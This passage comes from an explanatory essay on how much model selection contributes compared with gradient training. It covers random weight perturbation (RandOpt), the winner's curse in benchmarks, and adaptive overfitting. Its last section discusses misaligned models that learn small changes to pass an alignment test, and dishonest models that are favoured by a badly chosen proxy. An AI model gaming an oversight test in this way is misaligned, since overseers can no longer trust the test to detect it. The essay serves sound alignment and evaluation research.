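| Supervised fine-tuning, enlarged GSM8K set | Offered by the examples | 3 × 10⁷ |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 2,000 additions | Stored about particular examples | about 190 |
| Reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Offered by the rewards | at most 5.3 × 10⁶ |
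| Reinforcement learning, 13 parameters | Offered by the rewards | at most 9 × 10⁴ |
| Reinforcement learning, 13 parameters | Size of the update | 208 |
| Outer loop, 13 parameters | Choice of learning rate | 2.8 |
| Outer loop, Olmo 3 32B after pretraining | Choice of runs and checkpoints | about 7 to 18 |

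## Can a few bits of selection do the work of many gradient updates?

Olmo 3's pretraining text offered roughly a trillion times as many bits as developers later exerted by choosing among runs and checkpoints. Selection can still matter because bits don't all have the same effect. Most of the pretraining bits have little to do with any particular behaviour a developer wants, and a single choice between two models can determine something that pretraining did not.

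### What the bits are about

At 3 bits per token, a 500-token article on the history of Lisbon provides about 1,500 bits. Nearly all of them concern Lisbon or the way English sentences usually continue, and they hardly affect whether the model puts its answer to a maths problem where an automatic grader will read it. If two otherwise equal models differ in that habit, choosing the one with the higher score takes 1 bit and selects the model that has it.

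Reinforcement learning poses a similar puzzle. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most 1 bit per attempt, yet a few hundred updates can take a language model from rarely completing a task to completing it reliably. Large gains sometimes appear within ten updates, while ten updates of pretraining achieve almost nothing. One explanation is that the reward measures only success at the task, whereas the pretraining loss covers every word of the text, so most of the bits it provides are irrelevant to any one task.

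Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own successful answers can test this. Its loss provides information on every token, so it should beat reinforcement learning if only the number of bits mattered. In practice, it tends to do worse. Both methods train on much the same text, which suggests that the objective causes the difference. The 13-parameter experiment also fits this explanation, since training on rewards needed far smaller updates than training on worked solutions.

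A few bits of selection aren't enough when the model has a lot to learn, even if they are well targeted. For example, reinforcement learning from scratch needs enormous amounts of play to master simple video games that a person learns in minutes. It works so well on language models because pretraining has already brought them close to doing many tasks, so they need only a small change.

This argument is about rewards, and extending it to the outer loop is an inference. It seems reasonable, because when a developer keeps the best-scoring model, every bit of selection also goes toward the chosen score. An important difference is that a sweep has no gradient to follow, so the developer has to wait for a good model to turn up by chance.

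### The comparison with evolution

Evolution produced the human brain, which seems to show that a slow outer loop can achieve a great deal, but Pope argued that evolution is a poor guide to AI. The "sharp left turn" in the title of Pope's essay is a predicted sudden leap in the abilities of AI systems, like the leap in human abilities once brains could learn much faster than genes could change.

Most animals pass on their genes but not what they have learned. Human culture removed that bottleneck. Pope calculated that even if only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns reaches the next, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. AI training never had the bottleneck in this form, because the developer keeps the weights that gradient updates produce. On this view, the lasting effects of gradient descent are far larger than those of the outer loop, which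 was not true of learning compared with evolution in most animals.

Pope also pointed to model-agnostic meta-learning. Its outer loop looks for starting weights from which a model can adapt to many tasks, and its inner loop does the adapting. The original version spent 10 to 40 times as much compute on the inner loop as on the outer one, but later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop's compute. Pope took this as evidence that a huge imbalance between the loops is wasteful. The result also suggests that a model needs very little adaptation once its starting weights are good.

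The main reply disputes the use of ratios. Pope had written that a developer would repeat evolution's story only by giving the inner learner billions of times more optimisation power than the outer loop. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* questions the need for billions, since the inner learner would only have to be better at the optimisation that matters. It also objects that Pope seems to count only the explicit, deliberate pressure people apply and to leave out the actual effects of their actions. It adds that survival and reproduction still shape human culture in fundamental ways, although they have failed to make culture serve reproduction. A slow outer loop can therefore influence a much faster process without controlling it.

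This dispute was about sudden jumps in ability, and neither side tried to measure the selection in a sweep, but the objection to ratios still applies. If a model had a million gradient updates and six bits of selection, those counts don't show whether the updates or the selection produced a particular trait. A more direct test is to leave out the gradient updates after pretraining and see how much selection can achieve without them.

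### Five thousand random changes

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, ran this test. They took a pretrained model and made up to 5,000 variants of it by adding random noise to all its weights:

new weights = original weights + σ · (random noise)

Gan and Isola drew the noise for each variant from a normal distribution, with a separate seed for each variant and a σ, which sets the size of the changes, of 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003. They scored every variant on 200 training examples and kept the best 50. For each new question, they took the most common answer among these 50 models. The method, which they call RandOpt, uses no gradients, and no variant builds on another. The candidates are therefore independent draws from a fixed base distribution, as the formulas for the best of *n* require.

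They compared RandOpt with several standard methods at equal training compute. One was GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question. The table gives percentage scores for Olmo 3 Instruct with 7 billion weights.

| Task | Original model | Vote of the best 50 | GRPO, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (reach a target number by arithmetic) | 64.8 | 85.0 | 68.5 |
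| GSM8K (school maths) | 82.9 | 89.5 | 87.0 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 60.6 | 73.7 | 63.5 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad maths) | 28.7 | 35.4 | 27.9 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 65.9 | 75.1 | 70.8 |
| ROCStories (put a story's sentences in order) | 64.0 | 64.5 | 65.8 |
| USPTO (classify chemical reactions) | 27.2 | 43.0 | 51.0 |

RandOpt beat GRPO on five of the seven tasks, although GRPO had 200 rounds of updates. The largest gain was on Countdown, where RandOpt raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 10.8% to 63.6%. The same model scored 10.0% after GRPO.

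The comparison is uneven, as Gan and Isola acknowledge, because RandOpt's score comes from 50 answers to each question and GRPO's from one. When they also scored the gradient-trained models by a vote over 50 answers, those models reached about 79% on Countdown.

Part of the improvement was also superficial. Gan and Isola broke down the GSM8K results for a Qwen model with 3 billion weights. On 19.0% of the questions, the original model had the right number but in a form that the strict grader rejected, and the vote fixed the form. On another 12.3%, the original answer was wrong and the vote got it right. The original model was right and the vote wrong on only 0.7%. GRPO's gains were a similar mixture of fixed forms and corrected answers.

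Gan and Isola tested 500 variants on all seven tasks and found that those that did best on one task often did worse on others. The link between a variant's ranks on different tasks was weaker in larger models. We would expect this if selection bits go only to the chosen score. A developer who picks a variant for arithmetic can't assume it will be good at chemistry, and may lose some chemistry ability by choosing it.

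### Twelve bits or four hundred

Keeping the single best of 5,000 variants is log₂ 5,000, or 12.3 bits of selection. Keeping 50 is a choice among all the possible sets of 50:

log₂ (number of ways to choose 50 from 5,000) ≈ 400 bits

The choice can convey at most 400 bits. Many of the possible sets are practically the same, because swapping one decent variant for another would rarely change the outcome of a vote. Each variant in the set only had to rank in the top 1%, which takes 6.6 bits of selection.

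Choosing a set of 50 variants involves far more bits than choosing a single winner, but that doesn't mean a greater risk of rare traits. Suppose one variant in a thousand has some odd trait and the score happens to favour it strongly. About five of the 5,000 variants would have the trait. If the developer keeps only the best scorer, the probability that it has the trait is 99.3%, which is the chance that at least one variant does. If the developer keeps 50, the odd variants have about five of the 50 votes. The extra bits go towards choosing many separate members, and the developer then averages out their peculiarities.

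Either count is tiny compared with the information the search generates. Scoring 5,000 variants on 200 examples produces a million graded answers, or up to a million bits of reward if grading is pass-or-fail. The developer keeps 12.3 bits by one count and at most 400 by the other.

If selection caused the gains, a few hundred bits of it seem to have achieved as much as hundreds of gradient updates.

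### How much of the gain comes from selection?

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) reran the experiment with the original code and confirmed that the gains are real. It then tested which parts of the procedure were necessary. Adding noise to just one of the model's layers recovered much of the gain. Changing a single component within the first layer recovered at least 85% of the gain on Countdown.

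Finally, they left the weights alone altogether. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities. For each variant, Dufour and colleagues drew one random number ε for every token in the vocabulary and added a multiple of it to that token's logit. In effect, this multiplies the token's probability by a fixed factor, before rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1:

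new probability of a token ∝ original probability · e^(σε)

One variant might be slightly more likely to write "so" and less likely to write "therefore", and these biases stay the same at every step and for every question. The rest of the procedure was the same as before. The variants were scored on 200 examples, 50 were kept, and their answers were put to a vote.

These arbitrary preferences worked about as well as changing billions of weights. With 5,000 variants each, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Changing the logits was significantly better in three and significantly worse in three. Dufour and colleagues also found that small changes to the weights act mostly through the logits. At the noise level they used, a simple linear estimate of the effect on the logits correctly predicted 89.7% of the cases in which the noise changed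 the model's top-ranked token.

So the gains don't require a neighbourhood full of models with different skills. The variants may simply make different mistakes, which the vote cancels out. To test this, Dufour and colleagues had the original model answer each question 50 times with ordinary random sampling, which uses 0 bits of selection. The table shows the results on Countdown, in percent.

| Model | Original, one answer | Vote without selection | Vote of the best 50, weights changed | Vote of the best 50, logits changed |
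|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.3 | 7.2 | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 12.5 | 24.9 | 33.2 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 13.7 | 56.1 | 53.5 | 57.1 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 66.6 | 92.0 | 91.8 | 91.6 |

For the two larger models, voting without selection did about as well as selecting 50 variants out of 5,000. For the two smaller ones, selection added 5 to 15 percentage points. The benefit also depended on the task. On GSM8K, the smallest model did at least as well without selection, scoring 57.7%, against 55.3% when selecting variants with changed weights and 54.4% when selecting variants with changed logits. It could already solve many GSM8K problems but almost no Countdown puzzles. Selection seems to help when correct answers are too rare to win a vote without it.

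Gan and Isola had also tried voting without selection, but reported only 66.8% for the Olmo model on Countdown, while Dufour and colleagues found 92.0%. Selection appears responsible for most of the gain if the baseline is 66.8%, but unnecessary if it is 92.0%. Dufour and colleagues got their figure with the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, fixed at 0.7. They did not choose this value by looking at the test results.

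They also proved that selection can't improve ordinary random sampling. When a model draws fresh random numbers for every question, a lucky streak on the 200 scoring examples doesn't predict how it will do on the next question. Selection works only on differences that persist, such as a fixed change to the weights or a fixed preference for certain tokens. The same is true in Pope's account of evolution, where natural selection can accumulate changes in the genes but not what an animal learned.

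Even where selection clearly raised the score, it did not always find a more capable model. On the chemistry task, the 1.5-billion-weight model went from 6.3% to 31.9% with either kind of variant. A program that always gave the most common answer would score exactly the same. The selected variants had apparently learned nothing about chemistry and favoured the most common answer.

In an even simpler case from image recognition, Dufour and colleagues tested a vision model with 6.7 billion weights on Waterbirds, a two-class dataset made by pasting pictures of birds onto backgrounds that are sometimes misleading. The model's accuracy on the group of images where it did worst started at 78.9%. Changing its weights at random and selecting the best variants added 0.3 points, even though they retrained the final classifier for every variant. Changing only the scores of the two classes added 5.0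 points, as did a formula that shifted the threshold between the classes without any search. Very few bits of selection were enough because only one number, the threshold, had to change.

The language experiments only tested models with up to 7 billion weights, so larger models could still have useful variants that random changes to the logits would miss. In the models tested, though, the 400 bits of selection contributed much less than the original results suggest.

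### Keeping one model

A developer who releases a single model doesn't get the benefit of a vote, so the results for the best single variant are closer to ordinary model selection, and they are much weaker than the vote's. For the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, RandOpt's vote raised the GSM8K score from 58.8% to 76.4%, while the best single variant reached 67.9%. On MATH-500, the vote raised the score from 43.2% to 59.7%, while the best single variant reached 48.5%. So 12.3 bits of selection produced about half of the vote's gain on GSM8K and a third on MATH-500.

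Dufour and colleagues found even less with the 7-billion-weight Olmo model. The best variant on Countdown gained 11 points on the examples used to choose it but only 2.4 points on new ones (the next section explains this kind of gap). In a separate check on 200 new questions, a sample of the top variants averaged 69.7%, barely above the 69.4% average for random variants. The original model scored 67.7%.

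Gan and Isola then used gradient updates to put the benefit of the vote into one model. They had the 50 selected variants write 25,000 answers to 500 training questions, kept the answers to the harder questions, and fine-tuned the original model on them. The resulting model scored 74.9% on GSM8K, nearly as high as the vote. This extra training took about 2% as much compute as the search.

A cleverer search might find a better single variant. In *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) chose each new variant by fitting a statistical model to the scores so far. To make the search manageable, they changed the weights only along combinations of 64 random directions. They tried 200 variants this way and compared the winner with the best of 1,000 random ones. The figures are percentages on new questions, averaged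 over several runs.

| Task and Qwen2.5 model | Original | Best of 1,000 random variants | Best of 200, guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 0.5 billion weights | 0.4 | 6.8 | 9.3 |
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 12.2 | 14.6 | 15.1 |
| Countdown, 3 billion | 15.5 | 18.9 | 19.7 |
| GSM8K, 0.5 billion | 43.8 | 44.0 | 43.9 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 61.5 | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| MATH-500, 1.5 billion | 41.0 | 39.8 | 40.4 |

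The random search exerted 10 bits of selection, and the change it produced ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 6.4. Guided search did as well or slightly better with 200 variants, a fifth as many, but most differences between the two are smaller than the variation from run to run. Counting the guided search as log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits, would understate its selection, because it used earlier scores to choose later candidates rather than drawing them from a fixed base distribution.

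On MATH-500, where there was little improvement to find, guided search achieved the highest scores on the 200 examples used for selection, but the variants it selected did worse on new questions than the original model at both sizes tested. With the smaller model, accuracy fell from 30.7% to 28.6%. Where no variant was really better, a stronger search only fitted the selection examples more closely. Cendra and colleagues concluded that their method doesn't create gains that random sampling couldn't reach, but finds the available ones more efficiently.

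The exception was one run with the 3-billion-weight model on Countdown, where guided search found a variant that scored 34.5% on new questions, compared with an average of 19.7% over ten runs. Later runs did not find it again, even along the same 64 directions. Much better variants can evidently exist close to the original weights and still be hard to find.

In *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Lžičař likewise argued that good variants can be plentiful without being easy to find. The audit compared unrestricted random changes to a 7-billion-weight Qwen model with changes confined to a few directions, using Countdown puzzles and equal search budgets. The restricted search won in two of four test windows and lost in the other two. The result depended on the rule for selecting each search's best candidate. Picking candidates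 by their test results gave stronger scores, but a developer can't do that in practice. So good candidates were present, but the available scores often failed to identify them.

### How common the behaviour is to begin with

These results make more sense in terms of how many candidates already have the wanted behaviour. Gan and Isola define the solution density δ as the probability that a random variant beats the original model's score by at least some margin *m*:

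δ(*m*) = P(score of a random variant ≥ original score + *m*)

As with a pass-or-fail gate, getting such a variant takes −log₂ δ(*m*) bits of selection if the test is perfect.

Gan and Isola measured the density in Qwen2.5 models, using 500 random variants of each. The share of variants that at least matched the original on Countdown rose from 8% for the smallest model, with 0.5 billion weights, to 60% for the largest, with 32 billion, so the selection needed fell from 3.6 bits to 0.7. On GSM8K the share rose from about 0% to 64%, and the selection needed fell from more than 7 bits to 0.6. The density of variants that beat the original by a clear margin, such as 5 percentage points, also rose steadily with size.

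These figures describe benchmark scores, so a variant can count as a solution because it formats its answers better. They still help explain why selection improves some models more than others. RandOpt did not improve a 0.1-billion-weight GPT-2 and helped the 0.5-billion-weight Qwen model only a little on Countdown. It improved scores sharply starting at about 1.5 billion weights, but the advantage shrank again as the original models got better at the task.

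Without pretraining, RandOpt scored close to zero at every size. An untrained network may have weights somewhere that would solve Countdown, but they are such a tiny fraction of all possible weights that 12 or even 400 bits of selection would not find them. Gradient updates can reach them because each update moves the weights in a useful direction and the next starts from there.

In a much simpler experiment, selection helped only when training had made the right behaviour available without making it the default. Gan and Isola took small networks with different amounts and kinds of training in continuing curves, made 1,000 random variants of each, and looked for ones that correctly continued a straight line. All the variants of an untrained network failed. A network trained on a mixture of waves, lines and other shapes often continued the line with the wrong shape, but some of its variants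 got it right. A network trained only on straight lines was already nearly perfect, so selection didn't help.

This kind of search also seems to reach a limit. On Countdown, each doubling of the number of variants, or one more bit of selection, raised accuracy by roughly the same amount, but the gains levelled off in the largest searches. Gan and Isola suggest that further gains may require searching farther from the pretrained weights, where good solutions could again be too rare for random search.

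A few bits of selection can therefore replace many gradient updates only if earlier updates have already made the wanted behaviour common among models close to the starting one, and if the test can recognise it. Selecting for a behaviour that one candidate in 50 shows takes 5.6 bits. If only one candidate in a trillion shows it, selection takes about 40 bits, and no developer could train enough full-size models to get that many by keeping the best.

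Selection can also find behaviours that aren't skills. Gan and Isola also made random variants of Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, and used GPT-5.2 to score how well their images matched a colour word such as "blue". Selection found variants that tinted all sorts of scenes blue. They suggest that the area around a language model's weights may contain a similar variety of personalities, though they didn't measure this. If so, a few bits of selection would be enough to change a model's personality, even by accident while a developer is selecting for something else.

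## How much does picking the winner inflate its score?

The best random variant of the Olmo model lost most of its gain when Dufour and colleagues tested it on new examples. Developers should expect such a drop whenever they report the same score they used to pick the model.

A model's true accuracy is its average score over many fresh tests of the same kind. Its score on one test differs from this because of noise from the particular questions on that test. For a model chosen in advance, the noise averages zero. But a model is more likely to win when its noise is positive, so the winner's noise is positive on average. This effect is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder for an oil field has often overestimated the oil in it.

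If true accuracy and noise are both normally distributed and independent across candidates, the size of the effect follows a simple rule:

average inflation = (noise's share of the variance in scores) · (winner's lead over the average candidate)

If half the variance is noise, half of the winner's lead disappears on a fresh test. For Jordan's image classifiers, about 95% of the lead would disappear. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) connects this rule to the breeder's equation from genetics. A farmer who breeds from the best animals sees only the heritable part of their advantage in the offspring.

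### Information about the noise

Developers often don't know how much of the variance is noise, and they don't always choose by simply ranking one score. Russo and Zou (2016), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, proved a bound that holds for any way of choosing:

average inflation ≤ σ · √(2*I*)

The average covers all the tests the developer might have drawn. The noise in each score must have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. *I* is the mutual information, in nats, between the choice and the noise in the scores. It measures how much someone who saw the noise would learn about which candidate the developer picks.

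The proof compares two averages. Take one candidate, say model 7. Over all possible tests, its noise averages zero. Over only those tests that would lead the developer to choose model 7, its noise averages some other value, Δ. Moving the average of such noise by Δ requires a KL divergence of at least Δ²/(2σ²), which is the same fact that limits how far selection can raise an average score. The mutual information is itself an average KL divergence, between the noise given a particular choice and the noise in general. Weighting each candidate by its chance of winning therefore gives

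*I* ≥ average of Δ² / (2σ²)

The average inflation is the average of Δ, and the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares. So the square of the average inflation is at most 2σ²*I*, which means the average inflation is at most σ√(2*I*).

Suppose the developer keeps the top scorer among *n* equally good candidates with independent noise. The noise alone then decides the winner, so *I* is the entropy of the winner's identity, ln *n* nats, which is the maximum for any choice among *n* fixed candidates. The bound is therefore σ√(2 ln *n*), the familiar limit for the highest of *n* normal scores.

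The number of candidates gives only this maximum, and the true figure can be far lower. If one of 64 models is so good that it would win on any fresh test, noise doesn't affect the choice, so *I* and the bias are both zero. The same would be true with a million models. The choice still counts as 6 bits in the limit on rare traits, because that limit concerns which models training happened to produce. In the winner's curse, the models already exist and only the test questions vary.

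*I* is also zero if the developer chooses by something unrelated to the noise, such as scores on a separate set of questions. This is why a developer should select on one set and report the score on another. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, turned this into a procedure for tuned prompts and programs. They freeze a shortlist of candidates and split a pool of questions in two. They use the scores on one part to weight the candidates and the other part to compute the reported result. They repeat this over many splits and average the results.

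Choosing less greedily also reduces the bias. A developer who picks at random from the 8 top-scoring of 64 equally good candidates exerts ln 64 − ln 8 = 2.08 nats of selection, half as much as one who keeps the top scorer.

The bound can also be far too high. Russo and Zou describe a choice that depends entirely on noise but causes no bias. The equivalent in a sweep would be using the last digits of one model's score to draw lots among the others. If the models' noise is independent, the draw doesn't depend on whether the model it picks was lucky on the test.

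### Sixty-four candidates and a thousand questions

For accuracy on *N* right-or-wrong questions, σ is at most 1/(2√*N*), so the bound becomes

average inflation ≤ √(*I* / (2*N*))

With 64 equally good candidates and 1,000 questions, the average inflation is at most √(4.16/2,000) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points. If the models' true accuracy is 50% and their noise is independent, the winner's score is 3.7 points too high on average. At a true accuracy of 80%, the scores vary less and the inflation is about 3 points.

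The bound falls if one candidate is clearly best. The table assumes that this candidate wins on a given share of possible tests and that the other 63 are equally likely to win on the rest.

| How often the leader wins | Information (nats) | Limit with 1,000 questions (points) | Limit with 4,000 questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 64 (all equal) | 4.16 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 2.76 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
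| 90% | 0.74 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Assuming independent noise, the leader would need a true lead of about 6 points over equally good rivals to win 90% of the time on 1,000 questions. Quadrupling the number of questions halves the noise and makes the same lead more decisive, so with 4,000 questions the leader would win practically every time and the inflation would almost vanish.

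Real leaderboards show much less inflation than the raw count allows. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the inflation for 14 benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, which tests AI systems on 500 software engineering tasks. They drew 268 of those tasks at random, allowing repeats, ranked the systems again, and measured how far the new winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on all 500. They repeated this 5,000 times, averaged the differences, and scaled the result to the full test.

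SWE-bench Verified had 173 entries, so the bound on the inflation would be 7.2 points if they were all equally good. But Xu and colleagues estimated an inflation of 0.9 points for the two leaders, which had tied at 79.2%. Only a few entries had much chance of winning, and the top three took first place in 86% of the redraws. The systems also tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so a draw of easy tasks raises their scores together and gives none of them an advantage.

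Even 0.9 points can matter on a close leaderboard. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Across the 14 benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the highest on a test with only 50 tasks.

Xu and colleagues checked their method by choosing winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them on the other half. The winners' scores were 2.38 points too high on average, and the correction reduced the excess to 0.73 points. The estimates cover only luck in which tasks were drawn, not any tuning of the systems to the benchmark.

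### When earlier scores shape later models

In the comparisons so far, all the candidates existed before anyone saw a score. In an adaptive comparison, earlier results shape which candidates the developer makes next. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) began the theory of such comparisons. For *t* fixed models scored on *N* questions, the largest error among the scores grows in proportion to √(ln *t*/*N*). If each model can depend on earlier scores, the largest error grows in proportion to √(*t*/*N*) in the worst case.

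To evaluate 10,000 fixed models as accurately as 100, a developer needs a test only twice as long. In the adaptive worst case, the test must be 100 times as long.

An example adapted from *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) shows how an analyst could get an inflated score by picking the best model. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions whose right answers are coin flips, so no model can have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst submits 100 models that answer at random. Their scores average about 50%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and the best model scores about 54%.

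The analyst then builds one more model, which takes a majority vote of the first 100. Before the vote, it reverses the answers of any model that scored below 50%. Each voter is now right on about 51.3% of these questions. Combining 100 such small advantages raises the vote's score to about 60%, but it would score 50% on a fresh test.

| Random models tested first | Score of the best one | Score of the vote | True accuracy |
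|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% | 50% |

The number of models tested understates the selection here. The analyst tested 101 models, which would be 6.7 bits, but used each of the first 100 scores to decide whether to reverse that model's answers in the final vote. These 100 binary decisions selected one of 2¹⁰⁰ possible votes, or 100 bits, although the analyst tested only that one. Russo and Zou's bound still holds if *I* includes all 100 bits. A hundred bits are 69 nats, which allow an inflation of up to 18.6 points on 1,000 questions, and the vote's score is inflated by about 10.

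Smith also describes a more extreme case in which two queries are enough. The first returns an average whose decimal places encode the entire dataset, and the second exploits what the analyst learned from it. An ordinary accuracy score can't reveal that much, because a score on 1,000 questions has only 1,001 possible values and so carries at most 10 bits.

### Why practice seldom reaches the worst case

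Tuning hyperparameters is adaptive in this sense, and *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives it as a prominent example. But developers usually lower a learning rate or add some data, rather than build a model out of the random errors of a hundred others. Changes to the learning rate or data can't easily be fitted to the quirks of individual questions.

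Developers also tend to act on only a small part of the information in the scores. Dwork and colleagues show that if *k* bits can describe all the feedback so far, the analyst has at most 2^*k* possible next steps. Suppose a developer tries 100 changes one at a time, keeps each change only if it improves the score, and makes no other use of the scores. If at most five changes succeed, there are about 79 million possible sequences of successes and failures, which take about 26 bits to describe instead of 100. On a test with 1,000 questions, this lowers the limit on inflation from 18.6 points to 9.5.

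Similarity between models makes overfitting harder still. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that contemporary image classifiers were highly similar, and showed in theory and in experiments that this similarity lets a test set survive more reuse. Higher accuracy has the same effect. (A later section covers how much overfitting researchers have measured on shared benchmarks.)

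Hu and Tang measured the inflation in a loop that reuses one test. In each round, a language model wrote four new versions of its own instructions, tested them, and kept the best if it beat the current version. The loop ran for up to 20 rounds, or 80 new versions. Hu and Tang then compared the final score with accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection. Depending on the model and task, the final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 test questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

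These figures are well below even the limits for a fixed comparison, which for 81 versions (including the original) are 37 points with 16 questions and 9.3 points with 256. One possible reason is what Hu and Tang call lock-in. Once a lucky version has won, its successors must beat its inflated score on the same questions, so the loop accepts fewer of them. Lock-in may also block real improvements, and Hu and Tang didn't isolate its effect from others.

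Inflation well below the worst case can still hide a complete lack of progress. On one task, sorting bank customers' questions, the average reported gain was 12.5 points for the loops with 16 test questions. Accuracy on the 600 other questions had fallen by 0.6 points, within the margin of error. Stricter rules for accepting a new version didn't reliably help, and over whole runs, none of those Hu and Tang tested did better than keeping whatever scored highest.

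Other methods limit what each score reveals. Smith explains that adding a suitable amount of random noise to every reported score reduces the worst-case growth from √*t* to the fourth root of *t*. Blanc (2024), in *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis*, proved that it is enough to answer each query from a new random subset of the data and return only a few bits, without designing any noise. The amount of data needed then grows with the square root of the number of queries.

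Testing on a small set of unused questions is often simpler. Hu and Tang scored the first and current versions of the instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection. This removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. An error of that size is still too large to confirm a gain of a few points, which would take several hundred questions. If the developer uses the result to decide what to try next, those questions also become part of the selection.

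## Is selecting on a test different from training on it?

A developer with a test for some important quality can hold it back until training ends and discard any model that fails, or add it to the training objective so that gradient updates push the model towards passing. The two methods can produce very different results, even though both put pressure on the same score and selection looks like a gentler form of training.

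### One good idea in ten

Suppose a developer has a long list of ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one that pursues what its developers intend, and only one idea in ten works. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. A small change to the weights would be enough to make any failing model pass.

Suppose that of 100 models trained on random ideas, 10 are aligned and 90 are misaligned, and 9 from each group pass the test. A developer who holds the test back from training and keeps training new models on random ideas until one passes then has a 50% chance of ending up with an aligned one.

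Since 18% of models pass, the gate exerts −log₂ 0.18, or about 2.5 bits of selection, and the developer needs 5.6 runs on average to get a model that passes. A gate of that strength can make a trait at most 5.6 times as likely. This one makes alignment five times as likely, which is close to the maximum.

Now suppose the developer changes the training objective to penalize failing the test. Training can remove the penalty by making the small change that lets a misaligned model pass, after which the penalty has no further effect. Every model then passes, and the chance of alignment probably stays near 10%. Unlike the 50%, this figure can't be calculated from the set-up, because it rests on a judgement about how gradient descent would behave.

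The same thing happens with people. Someone who wants to give a prize to a French speaker could ask passers-by to translate a sentence, and the first to succeed would probably speak French. If a poster announced the sentence in advance, anyone could look up the translation.

The gap between selecting on a test and training on it widens as accidental passes become rarer. If only one misaligned model in a million passed by luck, about one in 100,000 of the models that passed would be misaligned. But if a small change is enough to pass, gradient updates can find it however rarely it turns up in ordinary training. The limit on rare traits therefore protects only a developer who selects on the test without training on it.

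### Three objections

The 50% figure depends on each idea working or failing independently, but real ideas tend to come from the same community and rest on the same understanding of neural networks. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that alignment is easy and every idea works, and a 90% chance that it is hard and none does. A developer who keeps trying ideas until a model passes will get a passing model either way, and it will be aligned only 10% of the time.

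In this case, the number of failures before a pass indicates how likely the model is to be aligned. A model that passes on the first attempt has a 50% chance of being aligned, compared with 10% on the second attempt and about 1% on the third. A developer should treat repeated failures as evidence against the whole list of ideas, and not just go on to the next one.

Reality is probably less extreme. If there is a 20% chance that half the ideas work and an 80% chance that none do, retraining until a model passes gives an 18% chance of alignment, which is better than 10% but far from 50%.

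Another objection is that good ideas may be rarer and tests weaker. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a passing model has about a 2% chance of being aligned. Such a test might still be strict. If it passes 20% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, it exerts 3.3 bits of selection but only doubles the chance of alignment, which takes 1 bit. The remaining selection favors whatever else helps a model pass.

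Several weak tests can add up if their errors are independent. Suppose every aligned model passes each test and half of the misaligned ones do. Selecting a model that passes seven such tests would raise the chance that it is aligned from 1% to 56%, and finding one would take about 56 runs. If the tests tend to miss the same misaligned models, the later ones add much less.

The third objection questions whether any test is really separate from training. Training objectives already contain many rough proxies for alignment. Pretraining text includes examples of honest behaviour and even descriptions of tests, and human raters reward answers that seem helpful. Leaving out one more proxy doesn't make the models a neutral sample. Bayes' rule gives the odds of alignment for a model that passes:

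odds after passing = odds before the test × P(an aligned model passes) / P(a misaligned model passes)

In the original example, the odds that a passing model is aligned are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, 1/9 × 9 = 1, or a 50% chance. Training on the test can change both factors. If every model learns to pass, the likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 1 and the test no longer helps distinguish aligned models from misaligned ones. But if the same training makes 60% of models aligned, the developer still does better than the 50% from using the test as a gate, and needs only one run. This might happen if the developer trains on the test early, while the model is too weak to fool it, and the good behaviour persists.

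A badly chosen proxy can also make things worse. A developer who rewards models for admitting few mistakes may penalise an honest model with small flaws and favour a dishonest one that never admits any.

This objection shows that holding a test back isn't always better. Whether training on the test helps depends on whether gradient descent first finds a real improvement or a way around the test. But training on it has a drawback that the formula leaves out. Once every model passes, the developer can no longer use the test to check whether the training worked. If the test had been held back, repeated failures would at least have revealed a problem.

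### When the highest score wins

The gate in the example exerts 2.5 bits of selection no matter how many runs the developer makes. But developers usually want the highest score they can get, and the selection then grows with every candidate. People often cite Goodhart's law here: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

A simple model, also used to explain the winner's curse, treats each score as true quality plus an error. If the two are independent and normally distributed, choosing the top scorer from a larger pool always raises the average true quality of the chosen candidate, though by less than the scores suggest.

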